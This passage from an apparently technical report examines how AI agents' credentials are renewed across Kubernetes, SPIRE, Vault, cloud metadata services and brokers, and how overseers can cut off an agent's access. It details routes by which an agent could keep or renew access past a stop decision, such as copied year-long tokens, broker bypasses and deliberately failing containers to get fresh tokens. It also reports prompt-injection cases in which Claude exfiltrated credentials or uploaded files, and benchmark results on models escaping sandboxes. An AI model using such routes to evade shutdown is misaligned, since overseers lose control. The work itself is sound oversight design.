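The one-hour default also understates how long a token can remain valid. Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*, the settings reference for version 1.35, lists an option, on by default, that extends automatically supplied tokens to as much as a year. The designers added it because older programs read the token once at startup and would fail when it expired. The API server recognises the automatic requests by the unusual lifetime they request, 3,607 seconds in the published examples. It issues a one-year token but reports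 the shorter lifetime to the kubelet, which still replaces the file about every 48 minutes. The sample token in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* expires 365 days after its issue.

So an agent that copies its token on the first day can use the copy for up to a year while the pod exists, even if the kubelet never renews the token. Tenable, a security company, advises operators to turn the extension off in a check it publishes for auditors. Until they do, a short expiry time in a pod's settings doesn't show that the agent will lose access soon after renewal stops.

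### SPIRE identities

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE server issues the identities, and a helper on each node delivers them. SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so "node helper" is clearer here. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, issuing an identity works like this:

1. The node helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it can use a document that identifies the machine, and elsewhere a key in a security chip.
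2. The server sends it the registration entries for that machine. Each entry pairs an identity with the properties a process must have to receive it, such as a user account, a file path or a Kubernetes service account.
3. The node helper obtains certificates for those identities and keeps them ready.
4. A workload connects to the helper on the same machine and requests its identity.
5. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system, looks up the properties of that process, and returns the certificate for the matching entry.

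SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs* explains that the workload needs no password or key to request its identity. That removes a secret that could leak, but any process with the right properties can make the request at any time. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* shows no limit on the rate of calls by default. If an entry identifies the workload by its user account, every command an AI agent runs under that account can get the identity too.

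The agent may also be able to obtain the proof in step 1. On Amazon's cloud, any program on a machine can usually fetch the machine's identity document. SPIRE accepts such a document only once per machine, so it rejects a second program that presents it. A key in a security chip is better protected, as long as the agent can't send requests to the chip.

An operator can stop SPIRE from renewing an agent's identity by deleting its registration entry. The node helper checks with the server every five seconds by default, so renewal stops soon after the deletion. Certificates already issued keep working until they expire. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default lifetime of one hour, and the node helper replaces each certificate halfway through. The current one has 30 to 60 minutes left when the operator deletes the entry, or 45 on average. SPIRE also issues identities as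 signed tokens that last five minutes, which are better for an agent that may have to stop soon.

An entry can carry an expiry date, but an operator shouldn't count on it to end a job's access on time. The date controls when SPIRE clears the entry from its database, and the server reference calls it "a data management feature and not a security feature".

### Cloud metadata services

A virtual machine rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can usually reach a metadata service at a fixed address that works only from inside the machine. Once an operator attaches a cloud identity to the machine, programs on it can get a short-lived credential for that identity with a simple web request. The provider supplies a new credential as the old one nears expiry.

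The provider runs the machine and already knows where these requests come from, so it doesn't require a secret to authenticate them. Any process that can reach the address can request a credential at any time, and an agent with a command line can do it in one or two commands. Amazon's newer version requires a program to open a session first. This stops outsiders who trick a web server into fetching an address for them, but an agent can open a session like any other program.

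Operators can keep the agent from getting credentials from the metadata service by blocking the service's address for the agent's user account, or by attaching no identity to the machine. Amazon also lets them limit how many network hops the service's reply may travel, which can stop it from reaching containers. If only a sidecar can reach the service, the agent can't renew credentials directly, but the sidecar still renews them without anyone deciding that it should.

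Detaching the identity from the machine stops new credentials from being issued, but existing ones may stay valid for hours. To cut access sooner, the operator has to change what the identity may do, because the cloud provider checks permissions on each call.

### Vault tokens and Vault Agent

HashiCorp Vault stores secrets and can also create temporary ones, such as a database login that it deletes when the lease ends. A program that logs in to Vault receives a token and presents it with each request.

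Vault normally attaches a policy named `default` to every new token. Unless somebody changes the settings, this policy lets a token's holder look up, renew and revoke that token, and extend leases whose identifiers it knows. Each renewal can restore the token's full TTL until the token reaches its maximum age, which is 32 days unless an administrator sets another value. An agent with a 15-minute token can therefore keep renewing it for a month.

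Suppose an operator issues a token with a 15-minute TTL at 10:00:

| Kind of token | Can the agent renew it under the default policy? | Latest expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 32 days later |
| Periodic | yes | none, if it renews at least every 15 minutes |
| Ordinary, with an explicit maximum TTL of two hours | yes | 12:00 |
| Non-renewable | no | 10:15 |
| Batch | no | 10:15 |

A batch token is an encrypted message that Vault doesn't store, so issuing many of them puts little load on Vault. But Vault can't revoke a batch token individually. If overseers decide at 10:07 to stop the agent, they can revoke a non-renewable service token at once. A batch token would keep working until it expires at 10:15, unless it has a parent token they can revoke. Batch tokens therefore suit lifetimes short enough that overseers can wait for them to expire.

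An operator can also let a token be renewed but reserve the renewing for somebody else. An outside renewer might create the agent's token like this:

`vault token create -policy=calendar-read -no-default-policy -ttl=15m -explicit-max-ttl=8h`

Vault returns the token together with an accessor, a reference that lets an authorised program renew or revoke the token but not use it to read secrets. The renewer keeps the accessor and passes only the token to the agent. Because the token lacks the default policy, Vault rejects the agent's attempts to renew it, provided the `calendar-read` policy doesn't allow them. If the renewer stops extending the token, the token expires within 15 minutes. The renewer can also revoke it immediately, and it expires after eight hours even if the renewer keeps extending it. Administrators can edit the default policy, so an operator should check the live server's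 version with `vault policy read default`.

Vault Agent is HashiCorp's ready-made sidecar, and again no AI is involved. It logs in to Vault with a credential such as the pod's Kubernetes token or a cloud identity, and writes the resulting Vault token to a file that the workload can read. It can also write secrets from Vault into configuration files. It renews the token until the token reaches its maximum age, then logs in again and writes a new one.

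Because of that second login, the limits in the table don't end the AI agent's access. With an explicit maximum of two hours, Vault Agent fetches a new token every two hours, and with a batch token it logs in every 15 minutes. To cap the AI agent's total access time, the operator has to limit the login. For example, in Vault's AppRole method a program logs in with an identifier and a secret, and the operator can make the secret valid for a single login. When the token from that login reaches its maximum age, Vault Agent can't get another.

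Shutting down Vault Agent may not stop the AI agent either. If the sidecar has written an ordinary token to the shared file, the AI agent can read it, and the default policy lets it renew that token for up to 32 days from issue. Operators can avoid this by having the login role issue 15-minute batch tokens. Then, if the sidecar stops, the AI agent's access to Vault ends within 15 minutes, as long as it can't log in by itself.

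When a Vault token expires or is revoked, Vault also revokes the temporary secrets it created for that token, such as a database login. This doesn't work for a fixed API key that Vault only stores, because the service that issued the key keeps accepting it.

### Renewal for as long as the workload runs

All four services continue to renew credentials by default while the workload is running, because they are designed to keep software working without human attention.

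| Service | Renewal continues while | To stop the next renewal | What already issued credentials are still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token | the pod exists | delete the pod, and shut down any controller that would replace it | about 90 seconds at the API server, or until expiry where services don't consult it |
| SPIRE certificate | a registration entry matches the process | delete the entry | 30 to 60 minutes |
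| Vault Agent | its login still works | disable the login role | until expiry, or until somebody revokes the token |
| Metadata service | the machine has a cloud identity | detach the identity | up to several hours |

In every case, the third column lists something the operator can change, which is an improvement on a refresh token in the agent's sandbox. But the agent keeps its access until somebody notices a problem and acts. By the chain test, the agent's credential leads back to something that doesn't expire by itself, such as a pod or a registration entry.

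Putting a time limit on the program may not invalidate its tokens. Kubernetes can end a pod that runs past a deadline, but the pod's record may stay in the API server until something deletes it. The tokens can remain valid while that record exists, so a copied token can keep working after the program stops, possibly for months if the one-year extension is on.

An operator can make renewal stop by default with a small program outside the governed system that deletes the pod or the registration entry unless an overseer has recently confirmed the job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a research system that gives an agent time-limited permissions for each subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. This keeps access out of the agent's control only if something other than the agent reports that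 the subtask has ended.

### What a sidecar shares with the agent

A sidecar usually runs in the same pod as the agent, so the two share more than they would on separate machines.

Containers in a pod share one network address, so any process in the pod can send requests to a sidecar that listens on localhost, including a process the agent started because of instructions planted in a web page. Kubernetes network rules also apply to the whole pod. An operator who lets the sidecar reach Vault therefore lets the agent reach it too, and only the lack of a credential keeps the agent from logging in.

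The agent may already have that credential, because Kubernetes mounts the pod's service account token in every container by default. If the sidecar logs in to Vault with this token, the agent can do the same and renew its own credentials. To prevent this, the operator turns off automatic mounting and puts a separate token, valid only for Vault, in a volume that only the sidecar mounts.

Running the agent and its sidecar under different user accounts won't protect a token in a shared volume. In the 2019 design, Kubernetes makes the token file private when all the containers run under one account. If the accounts differ and the pod has no common file group, Kubernetes makes the file readable by everyone. Separate accounts still help when the pod is set to let containers see each other's processes, because an agent running under the sidecar's account might then be able to read secrets from the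 sidecar's memory.

Containers on a node also share the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a fault in the kernel or in the software that starts containers can let a program escape its container. Rashidi cites a 2024 fault in the container software runc that let a specially made container reach the host's files. Agent sandboxes built on runc are exposed to the same kind of fault. Rashidi also reports that capable language models found and exploited known weaknesses planted in containers for a test called SandboxEscapeBench. The test doesn't measure how often a model would escape from a well-maintained system, but it does show that an agent may find a weakness itself.

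An escape to the node does more damage than the theft of one sidecar's secret, because it exposes the kubelet's credentials, which can be used to obtain tokens for every pod on the node.

gVisor, a sandbox made by Google, reduces this risk by intercepting a container's system calls before they reach the node's kernel. But in Kubernetes it normally puts a whole pod into one sandbox. It therefore protects the node from the agent without putting a second kernel between the agent and a sidecar in the same pod. An operator who wants that protection has to move the renewer into its own pod, preferably on another node, or use a remote broker.

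### The credential sidecar in "Caging the Agents"

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and each had its own virtual machine on Google's cloud. An audit on 11 March 2026, carried out by another AI agent, found four serious problems with stored credentials:

- One machine's shell startup file, which runs whenever a user opens a command line, contained 12 API keys, including one for GitHub.
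- On the same machine, every user account could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials.
- A second machine had the same fault.
- A third machine's startup file contained a key for Amazon's model service.

The company fixed these the same day by deleting the keys from the startup files and restricting who could read the credential files. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, and unless the company did, any copy made earlier would still have worked. The fix also left backups of the startup files, which would contain the keys unless somebody removed the keys from them. Restricting a file to its owner doesn't keep out an agent that runs as the owner. Less serious findings, including token files in two agents' workspaces, were still open when the paper appeared.

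The proposed remedy is a sidecar in each agent's pod. The agent sends its model provider request, without a key, to a local port. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. It also restricts the rate, size and destinations of requests. The keys are in Kubernetes Secrets, the cluster's store for passwords, and access rules limit who can read them.

This design protects the keys better than the startup files did, because the agent never holds one. But the sidecar doesn't renew anything, because it appears to use long-lived keys. With no expiry, the agent keeps its access as long as the sidecar answers its requests. An overseer could end that access almost immediately by making the sidecar refuse them, but the published design has no switch for this.

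The planned network rules would also let one agent bypass the sidecar. The security-audit agent could reach Google's metadata service and request fresh tokens for whatever cloud identity its machine has.

Maiti's claim that the sidecar "eliminates the entire class" of exposures found in the audit goes beyond the evidence. The audited fleet ran on virtual machines, while the sidecar belongs to a Kubernetes system that the paper calls the current migration target. The paper reports no attempt to extract a key from a running sidecar, and no measurement of how long an agent keeps access after somebody decides to stop it. Maiti says the deployment lasted 90 days, but the dated steps cover 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

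Maiti also matches the proposed defences to 11 cases from an earlier study, in which researchers tricked OpenClaw agents into disclosing emails and obeying strangers. Maiti again argues from the design, without repeating the attacks. Maiti credits the sandbox, the network rules and the rules for handling prompts, but doesn't credit the credential sidecar with stopping any of the 11.

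## Brokers that hold the credential and make the call

The sidecar that Maiti proposes is a simple broker, because it adds the key to each request and never gives it to the agent. Vault Agent and the kubelet instead give the workload a working credential and keep replacing it.

Operators mostly use brokers to prevent credential theft. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a harmful prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. If the credentials had been out of Claude's reach, it could not have sent them.

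With a broker, the agent has no service credential to refresh, so the broker can renew the stored one on any schedule, or keep a permanent key, without affecting how long the agent can act. That depends on how long the broker accepts the agent's requests and who can extend that period.

### One call through a broker

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. In one of their examples, an agent calls a language-model service that requires an API key:

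1. The agent connects to the broker and opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is connecting, so the agent can't pose as another program.
2. The agent asks for permission to make a particular kind of call. In the example, it may only send data in a fixed format to one address at `api.example.com`. It refers to the key by name and never sees it.
3. The broker checks this against its policy, which may allow it, refuse it or require a further approval. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in this session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.
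4. The agent sends the call with the handle, a sequence number, the time and a number it hasn't used before. The broker rejects the call if the handle has expired, if somebody has revoked it, or if the message repeats an earlier one.
5. The broker compares the call's destination, size and format with the permission. It also refuses any authorization header, the part of a web request that normally carries a credential, that the agent has added. If everything is in order, the broker adds the real key.
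6. The broker sends the request to the service, which treats it as an ordinary request from the key's owner.
7. The broker removes any credentials from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.
8. The broker records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The broker needs to filter the service's replies because an error message may repeat the key. A filter that searches for the stored key won't catch a newly created one, so the broker's policy should also refuse calls that create credentials.

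The policy check covers the form of a call and can't establish its purpose. If an agent with permission to send email writes a harmful message, the broker will still add the key and send it. A limit on the number of calls reduces the damage, but somebody still has to notice the problem and tell the broker to stop.

### Refusing the next request

Suppose the broker holds a key that the service will accept for another six months, and the overseers tell the broker to stop serving one agent. The broker refuses the agent's next request, and the agent can't call the service directly because it doesn't have the key. The overseers don't have to contact the service or wait for the key to expire.

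The stop time has three parts. Let d be the time the decision takes to reach the broker, a the longest the broker reuses an earlier approval before checking again, and c the length of the longest call. The agent could start a call just before its last approval runs out, so the stop time is at most

d + a + c.

If the message takes 5 seconds, the broker rechecks its policy every 30 seconds, and the longest call lasts a minute, the agent stops within 95 seconds, and the credential's six-month lifetime doesn't affect that limit.

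A connection that stays open for hours would make c very large. Unlike a server that only issues tokens, a broker carries the agent's traffic, so it can avoid this by closing the agent's open connections when it receives the order to stop.

This arrangement is especially useful for services that accept only broad keys. Surapani and colleagues note that a static API key usually covers a whole account, that people revoke such keys by hand and irregularly, and that nothing ties the key to a task or a period. A broker can limit use of the key to a particular task and period. If ten agents use one key through the broker, the overseers can stop one of them without revoking the key and stopping the other nine.

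To apply such limits, the broker has to understand requests to the service. This is easy when reading and deleting have different web addresses. But some services take every operation at a single address, so the broker has to interpret the body of each request to tell a harmless query from a deletion.

The agent still has to prove to the broker which session it belongs to, and by the chain test that proof is now the credential to follow. In CapSeal, a handle expires, but the agent can ask for another, which the same policy will normally allow. So although CapSeal's broker holds the key and decides whether to approve each request, the agent can keep triggering the renewal of its own permission indefinitely, unless the overseers change the policy or the policy requires a person's approval.

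### Delivery models in the CB4A draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares three ways for a broker to give an agent access. Hartman works at the SANS Institute, a security training organization. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it reports no implementation or tests. In late August 2026, the IETF's tracker listed only the first version, from 29 March, and no IETF group had adopted it. That version was due to expire on 30 September, so the draft has lapsed unless Hartman has submitted a new one.

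CB4A splits the broker into two parts. One decides whether to approve a request and never touches a credential. The other has access to the vault but acts only on a signed approval. For each credential, the agent submits a signed form that names the service, the action, the time needed and the reason. In the draft's example, an agent asks for 60 seconds of access to post a summary in one Slack channel.

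The part of the broker that decides on requests must ignore the agent's stated reason, which goes into the log for investigators. This way, the agent can't win more access by writing a better explanation. The broker decides based on the agent's identity, the policy and the agent's usual pattern of requests. The agent has some influence over that pattern, because it is made up of the agent's own past requests.

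Once the broker approves a request, it can provide access in one of three ways:

| | Proxy gateway | Short-lived token | Wrapped key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | no credential for the service | a narrow token that lasts seconds to minutes | the real long-lived key, which the broker schedules for revocation |
| Advantages | strongest isolation; the broker can inspect and filter all traffic; works with any service | the agent calls the service directly; the broker only issues tokens; large cloud providers already support it | works with any service; simple to build |
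| Costs | an extra network trip for every call; a possible bottleneck and single point of failure; the broker must understand each service's format | the agent holds a real credential in memory; the service must support short-lived tokens and sets how narrow they can be | the agent holds the real key; revocation depends on the service; if it fails, the key keeps working |
| What ends access after a decision to stop | the broker refuses the next call | the token expires | the service revokes the key |

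Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the main method, mostly because with them the agent's traffic doesn't pass through the broker. The proxy is for services that can't issue such tokens or can't check that a token belongs to the agent's cryptographic key. The wrapped key is a last resort for old services.

The proxy can stop an agent sooner, by up to the lifetime of one token. With 60-second tokens, that difference is small. But very short tokens lose some of their speed advantage. An agent that makes one call every two minutes would need a new 60-second token, and so an extra trip to the broker, for every call.

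Unlike an expiring token, the wrapped key keeps working until revocation succeeds, and so does any copy the agent has made.

CB4A calls its leases non-renewable, meaning nobody can extend an issued token. But when a token expires, the agent can submit another request, and the broker approves low-risk requests automatically. The agent's identity comes from SPIRE and lasts an hour by default. Hartman requires the agent to prove its identity again after that, but SPIRE lets it do so whenever it asks. To end the agent's access, the overseers have to change the broker's policy or delete the agent's registration entry. Any token already issued expires soon after.

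### Ways around the broker

A broker's refusal stops an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. The agent might have another copy of the credential or use one that belongs to someone else, or the service might not require a credential.

Hartman requires that the agent have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read secrets and no access to files that store them, so that it can't get its own copy of the credential. Hartman also recommends firewall rules that block direct traffic to the services behind the broker, because a compromised agent won't choose to go through the broker. Another suggestion is to make the service's name resolve to the broker's address, but this alone wouldn't stop an agent that already knows the service's IP address. Operators can look for leaks by comparing the service's log with the broker's. A call that appears only in the service's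 log means that somebody is using the credential without going through the broker.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper about an authorization gateway for agents, ranks three defences against bypassing the gateway. The weakest is a program that reads the agent software's settings and reports an error if the agent has built-in command-line, file or web tools that duplicate the gateway's. A stronger one is a closed network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is a broker that holds all the secrets, because a tool that gets around the gateway has no secret to use. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the secret only after authorising the call.

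The closed network is still necessary, because withholding credentials doesn't keep an agent out of services that don't require them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live Model Context Protocol servers, more than 40 per cent of which offered tools without authentication. An agent that can connect to one of these servers can keep using it even after the broker has refused all its requests.

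An agent can also use another person's credential, as happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine behind a proxy that allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to function. An outsider could plant instructions and a key to their own Anthropic account in one of the user's files, and Claude would then upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy let this through because it checked only the destination.

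Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token, and concluded that allowing a web address grants access to every function available there. The same weakness would undermine a decision to stop an agent, because if the broker forwards requests regardless of which key they carry, an agent that has found a key elsewhere can continue after the broker withdraws its own. The broker therefore has to remove or refuse credentials that the agent supplies, as CapSeal does.

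### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that runs long jobs for customers. The service has three main parts. The session is a lasting log of everything that happens in a job. The harness is the program that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox is the container where the agent runs code and edits files.

In the original design, all three shared one container with the credentials, so to get them an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Stolen tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens, but thought this relied on assuming what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, which was becoming unsafe as models grew more capable. Instead, it moved the harness out of the container and set out to keep tokens out of reach of the code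 Claude writes.

For Git, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to clone the repository when the sandbox starts, and sets up the connection so that the agent can later push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain how the connection keeps the token away from other programs in the sandbox. The usual way to add a token to a Git connection stores it in a configuration file that those programs could read, so the protection depends on Anthropic using a different method.

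Anthropic also doesn't say how long the Git token lasts or what, if anything, replaces it during a long job. If nothing replaces it, Git access ends when the token expires. But if a container fails, Claude can decide to retry, and the harness then sets up a new container from a standard recipe. If that recipe fetches a fresh Git token, Claude could renew its access by making its container fail and retrying. An operator can prevent this by setting a deadline for the whole job that a new container doesn't extend.

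Claude reaches other services through a broker. Anthropic stores the OAuth tokens for these services in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool for one of them, the call goes to a proxy with a separate token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching OAuth token from the vault and calls the service. The harness never receives the OAuth token.

Who renews the session token is important for stopping an agent, but Anthropic doesn't specify this. It also doesn't say how long the token lasts or whether ending a session cancels it immediately. The failure of any one component doesn't end the job. If the harness crashes, for example, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If the token is valid for as long as the session exists, the agent can use the proxy until somebody ends the session. If the token is short-lived and a component outside the sandbox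 renews it, overseers could stop the agent by stopping the renewals.

Anthropic says Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. For each session, the virtual machine gets a token with fewer permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login. This gives overseers a way to stop one session, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the token expires by itself.

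### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes on a developer's computer or a company's servers. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, a gateway outside the sandboxes manages credentials and policies. A supervisor in each sandbox starts the agent with reduced privileges and sends its traffic through a proxy.

The agent's environment contains a placeholder where a program would normally find a token. An ordinary tool, such as GitHub's command-line program, puts the placeholder into its request as it would a real token. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token before forwarding the request, so developers don't have to rewrite their tools to use a broker.

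NVIDIA's *Providers* describes two checks before the proxy does this. The network policy must allow that program to reach that destination, and OpenShell must permit the credential at that host, port and path. The built-in GitHub settings allow the token at `github.com` and `api.github.com`. If the agent sends the placeholder to another site, even one that the network policy allows, the proxy returns an error. It also refuses unknown placeholders and those whose credential has expired.

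NVIDIA restricted where a credential can go fairly recently. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed the restriction as a planned feature. Before NVIDIA added the restriction, an agent that sent a placeholder to any site the network policy allowed could have caused the proxy to send the real key there.

The gateway renews the service credentials. It stores what it needs to renew each one, such as a refresh token or a client password, separately from the current access token, and only the access token goes to the sandbox. A background process requests a new token shortly before the old one expires, ten minutes before in NVIDIA's sample output. The agent can't read the refresh token and doesn't trigger the refresh. But like the kubelet, the gateway renews on schedule without checking whether the job should continue.

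The supervisor logs in to the gateway on behalf of the sandbox and keeps that connection open, and the agent presents no session token of its own. The proxy identifies the program behind each request. NVIDIA doesn't say how long the supervisor's login lasts or what renews it. Because the supervisor and the agent run in the same sandbox, keeping the agent from using that login depends on the agent's reduced privileges.

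Operators have several ways to end an agent's access to a service, and they work at different speeds:

- Deleting the refresh settings stops the next renewal, but the current access token works until it expires.
- Changing the network policy blocks the destination as soon as the supervisor receives the update.
- Detaching the credential from the sandbox removes its placeholder from programs that start later. Programs that are already running, which may include the agent, keep theirs.

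Detaching a credential may not stop a running agent. It removes the network rules that came with the credential, which blocks the agent unless another rule allows the destination. If the operator's own rules allow it, the result depends on whether the proxy still accepts the old placeholder. NVIDIA writes that a running sandbox retains earlier versions of credentials and rejects them once they expire, so an unexpired version may still work. An operator who needs to cut off access quickly should change the network policy or shut down the sandbox.

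All of these changes have to reach the supervisor. If it loses contact with the gateway, it keeps using the last settings that worked and won't receive an order to stop. Access then lasts until the access token expires, because the proxy won't use an expired credential and only the gateway can renew it. A permanent API key has no such limit unless the operator adds one.

OpenShell lets operators record an expiry time for any stored credential, including a permanent key. An operator could set it 15 minutes ahead and have a program outside the sandbox keep extending it as long as an overseer confirms the job. If the confirmations stopped, the agent would lose access within 15 minutes, even if the service would accept the key for years. NVIDIA doesn't describe this use, but the existing commands appear to allow it.

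OpenShell also controls the agent's access to its language model. According to NVIDIA's promotional page *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway*, the agent sends its requests to a special address, `inference.local`, where a router removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one. NVIDIA says a change to the stored key reaches every sandbox within about five seconds, so an operator could quickly stop an agent's reasoning by replacing its model key with an invalid one. The change affects every sandbox that uses the same record, so an agent needs its own record if the operator wants to stop it alone.

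NVIDIA uses another broker in NemoClaw, its software for running agents such as Hermes on OpenShell. For tools that use OAuth, a program on the host keeps the refresh token in memory and saves only a cryptographic fingerprint of it to disk, so someone who copies the disk cannot recover the token. OpenShell holds a different token that can only be used to ask that program for access.

People who manage the gateway have their own login. NVIDIA's *Gateway Authentication* shows that their certificates and tokens are stored in a folder in their home directory. On a laptop that runs both the gateway and the sandboxes, the operator has to keep that folder out of every sandbox, because an agent that could use those files might be able to attach credentials to its own sandbox.

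### Signed and encrypted traffic

Replacing a placeholder works when a request contains the key itself. Amazon's cloud instead requires the caller to sign the contents of each request with a secret key. If the agent signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and replacing the placeholder afterwards doesn't correct it. OpenShell's proxy therefore signs these requests again with the real key.

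The proxy must also be able to read the traffic. It can't replace placeholders in connections that it passes along encrypted or that don't use HTTP, and it leaves cookies and some kinds of message body unchanged. If a service needs a credential in one of these places, the operator has to use a different broker or give the agent a real credential.

When an agent uses CapSeal to run a command on another computer over SSH, the broker runs the whole command. The agent names an approved command and its arguments. The broker checks that it has reached the right computer, logs in with the private key, and returns a limited amount of output. Jin and colleagues considered letting the agent request signatures from the key instead, but decided against it because the broker couldn't easily restrict what the agent used them for. Many developer tools rely on requesting signatures this way and would need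 changes to work with CapSeal.

### Tests of CapSeal

*CapSeal* includes results, although its abstract refers to an "evaluation plan". Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that give the agent its credentials directly. They used fixed prompts and scripted programs on a local test network.

When a prompt asked the agent to reveal a web service's API key, both baseline systems revealed it in every trial and CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, no system revealed an SSH key, successfully called a forbidden destination, or ran a forbidden command. Since the baseline systems also had no failures, those tests provide no evidence that CapSeal's policy checks prevent misuse. All three systems completed every legitimate task.

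| Median time per call | Direct call | Through CapSeal | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms | 0.149 ms |
| SSH command | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms | 0.208 ms |

Jin and colleagues timed 500 calls for each system and protocol. The delays they measured are negligible next to a language model's response time, but the broker and the services were on the same machine or close to each other. A broker farther away adds a network trip to each call. If that trip takes 20 milliseconds, an agent that makes 1,000 calls one after another finishes 20 seconds later, which is still a short delay for most jobs.

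Jin and colleagues don't measure how quickly revocation takes effect. Their design cancels a handle immediately, so the delay should be about one call, but an agent could then request a new handle. They also assume that an attacker doesn't have administrator rights on the machine, an assumption that wouldn't be needed if the broker ran on another machine.

### Tests of "Delegation Without Trust"

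Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python to control agents that pass work to other agents. A person's approval produces the first token. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues the second agent a short-lived token that permits no more than the first agent's token and works only with the second agent's identity. The broker checks the token at every tool call without consulting a language model, and revoking a token also revokes those derived from it.

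They tested four threats:

- An outsider manipulates an agent into misusing authority that it properly holds.
- A thief copies a token and uses it from elsewhere.
- Planted instructions lead an agent to use permissions beyond those its task requires.
- An outsider takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a "default runtime" they wrote, which was meant to represent common practice. It gives one broad token to the main agent, passes the same token to every sub-agent and tool, and relies on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. Scripts played the attackers and the hijacked agents, and no live model took part. All four attacks succeeded against the default runtime, and the broker blocked all four.

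This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The default runtime has no check outside the model, and the scripts assumed that the attacker controlled the model, so the attacks on that runtime could hardly have failed. The test confirms that the broker's code enforces its rules in these cases, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed against real agents. The broker also blocks misuse of an agent's legitimate authority only when the harmful action falls outside the task's permissions.

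Dantuluri and Sundi also attacked the broker in 11 ways, including with expired tokens and tokens derived from a revoked one. The broker resisted all 11 attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under the shared token. A stolen token did work when the thief could also present the victim's identity, so the design depends on a reliable way to identify each agent. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, without a network trip. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles, and they haven't released the test code.

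The 11 attacks don't include the one that matters most for renewal, in which an agent exchanges its token for one that expires later. Under the broker's rules, a new token can only add restrictions to the old one. If the expiry time counts as a restriction, an agent can't extend its access past the original token's expiry by delegating to another agent. If each exchange sets a new expiry time instead, two agents could keep extending their access by passing the task back and forth.

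## How an agent may ask for more time

Whether an agent holds a short-lived token or works through a broker, its permission will sometimes run out before a job is finished. Choosing a better limit at the start doesn't solve this, because nobody can predict exactly how long an agent will take. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), an article for the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, points out that the same agent can take a different route through the same task on consecutive runs. A job that usually takes 40 minutes may occasionally take four hours.

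It is usually better to grant a short time and extend it for the few jobs that need it than to grant every run four hours, which would leave most runs' credentials working for more than three hours after the runs finished. Artis estimates the waste for 100 agents that finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. At 1,000 rounds a day, the tokens stay valid for a total of 21,666 hours beyond the work that needed them. That rate isn't possible, because an agent can fit at most 720 two-minute tasks into a day, but 720 rounds would still leave 15,600 excess hours.

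The agent is often the first to find out that a job will overrun. It can report this in an extension request, but the renewer can refuse, and if nobody reads the request, the credential still expires on schedule.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent is copying a company's invoices from an old database to a new one. It started at 09:00 with permission to work until 10:00, and by 09:40 it has copied about half. An exchange that gives it more time, with several parts taken from Hartman's CB4A draft, could go like this:

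1. The agent sends a signed request to the renewer. The request identifies the run, the expiry the agent wants moved (10:00), the extra time (an hour) and the permissions it still needs. It also includes a reason, the time and a unique number, so that the renewer can reject copies.
2. The renewer looks up the facts it needs in its own records and in systems that the agent can't edit.
3. The renewer approves the request, refuses it, refers it to a person, or grants less than the agent asked for. If the agent no longer needs to read customers' addresses, for example, the renewer can drop that permission.
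4. The renewer works out the new expiry, 11:00.
5. The renewer issues a new access token, or tells the broker to keep accepting the agent's calls until 11:00. It doesn't hand over a refresh token, which would let the agent skip this exchange next time.
6. The renewer logs the request and the decision, including refusals and requests that nobody answered.
7. If no decision arrives in time, the old expiry stands and the agent loses access at 10:00.

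The signature shows which agent sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but the contents may still be false. The renewer therefore needs its own source for each fact that affects the decision:

| Question | Where the renewer looks | What could go wrong if the agent supplied the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is asking? | the identity that the platform gave the process | it could ask in another agent's name |
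| How long has the job run, and how many extensions has it had? | the renewer's log | it could understate both |
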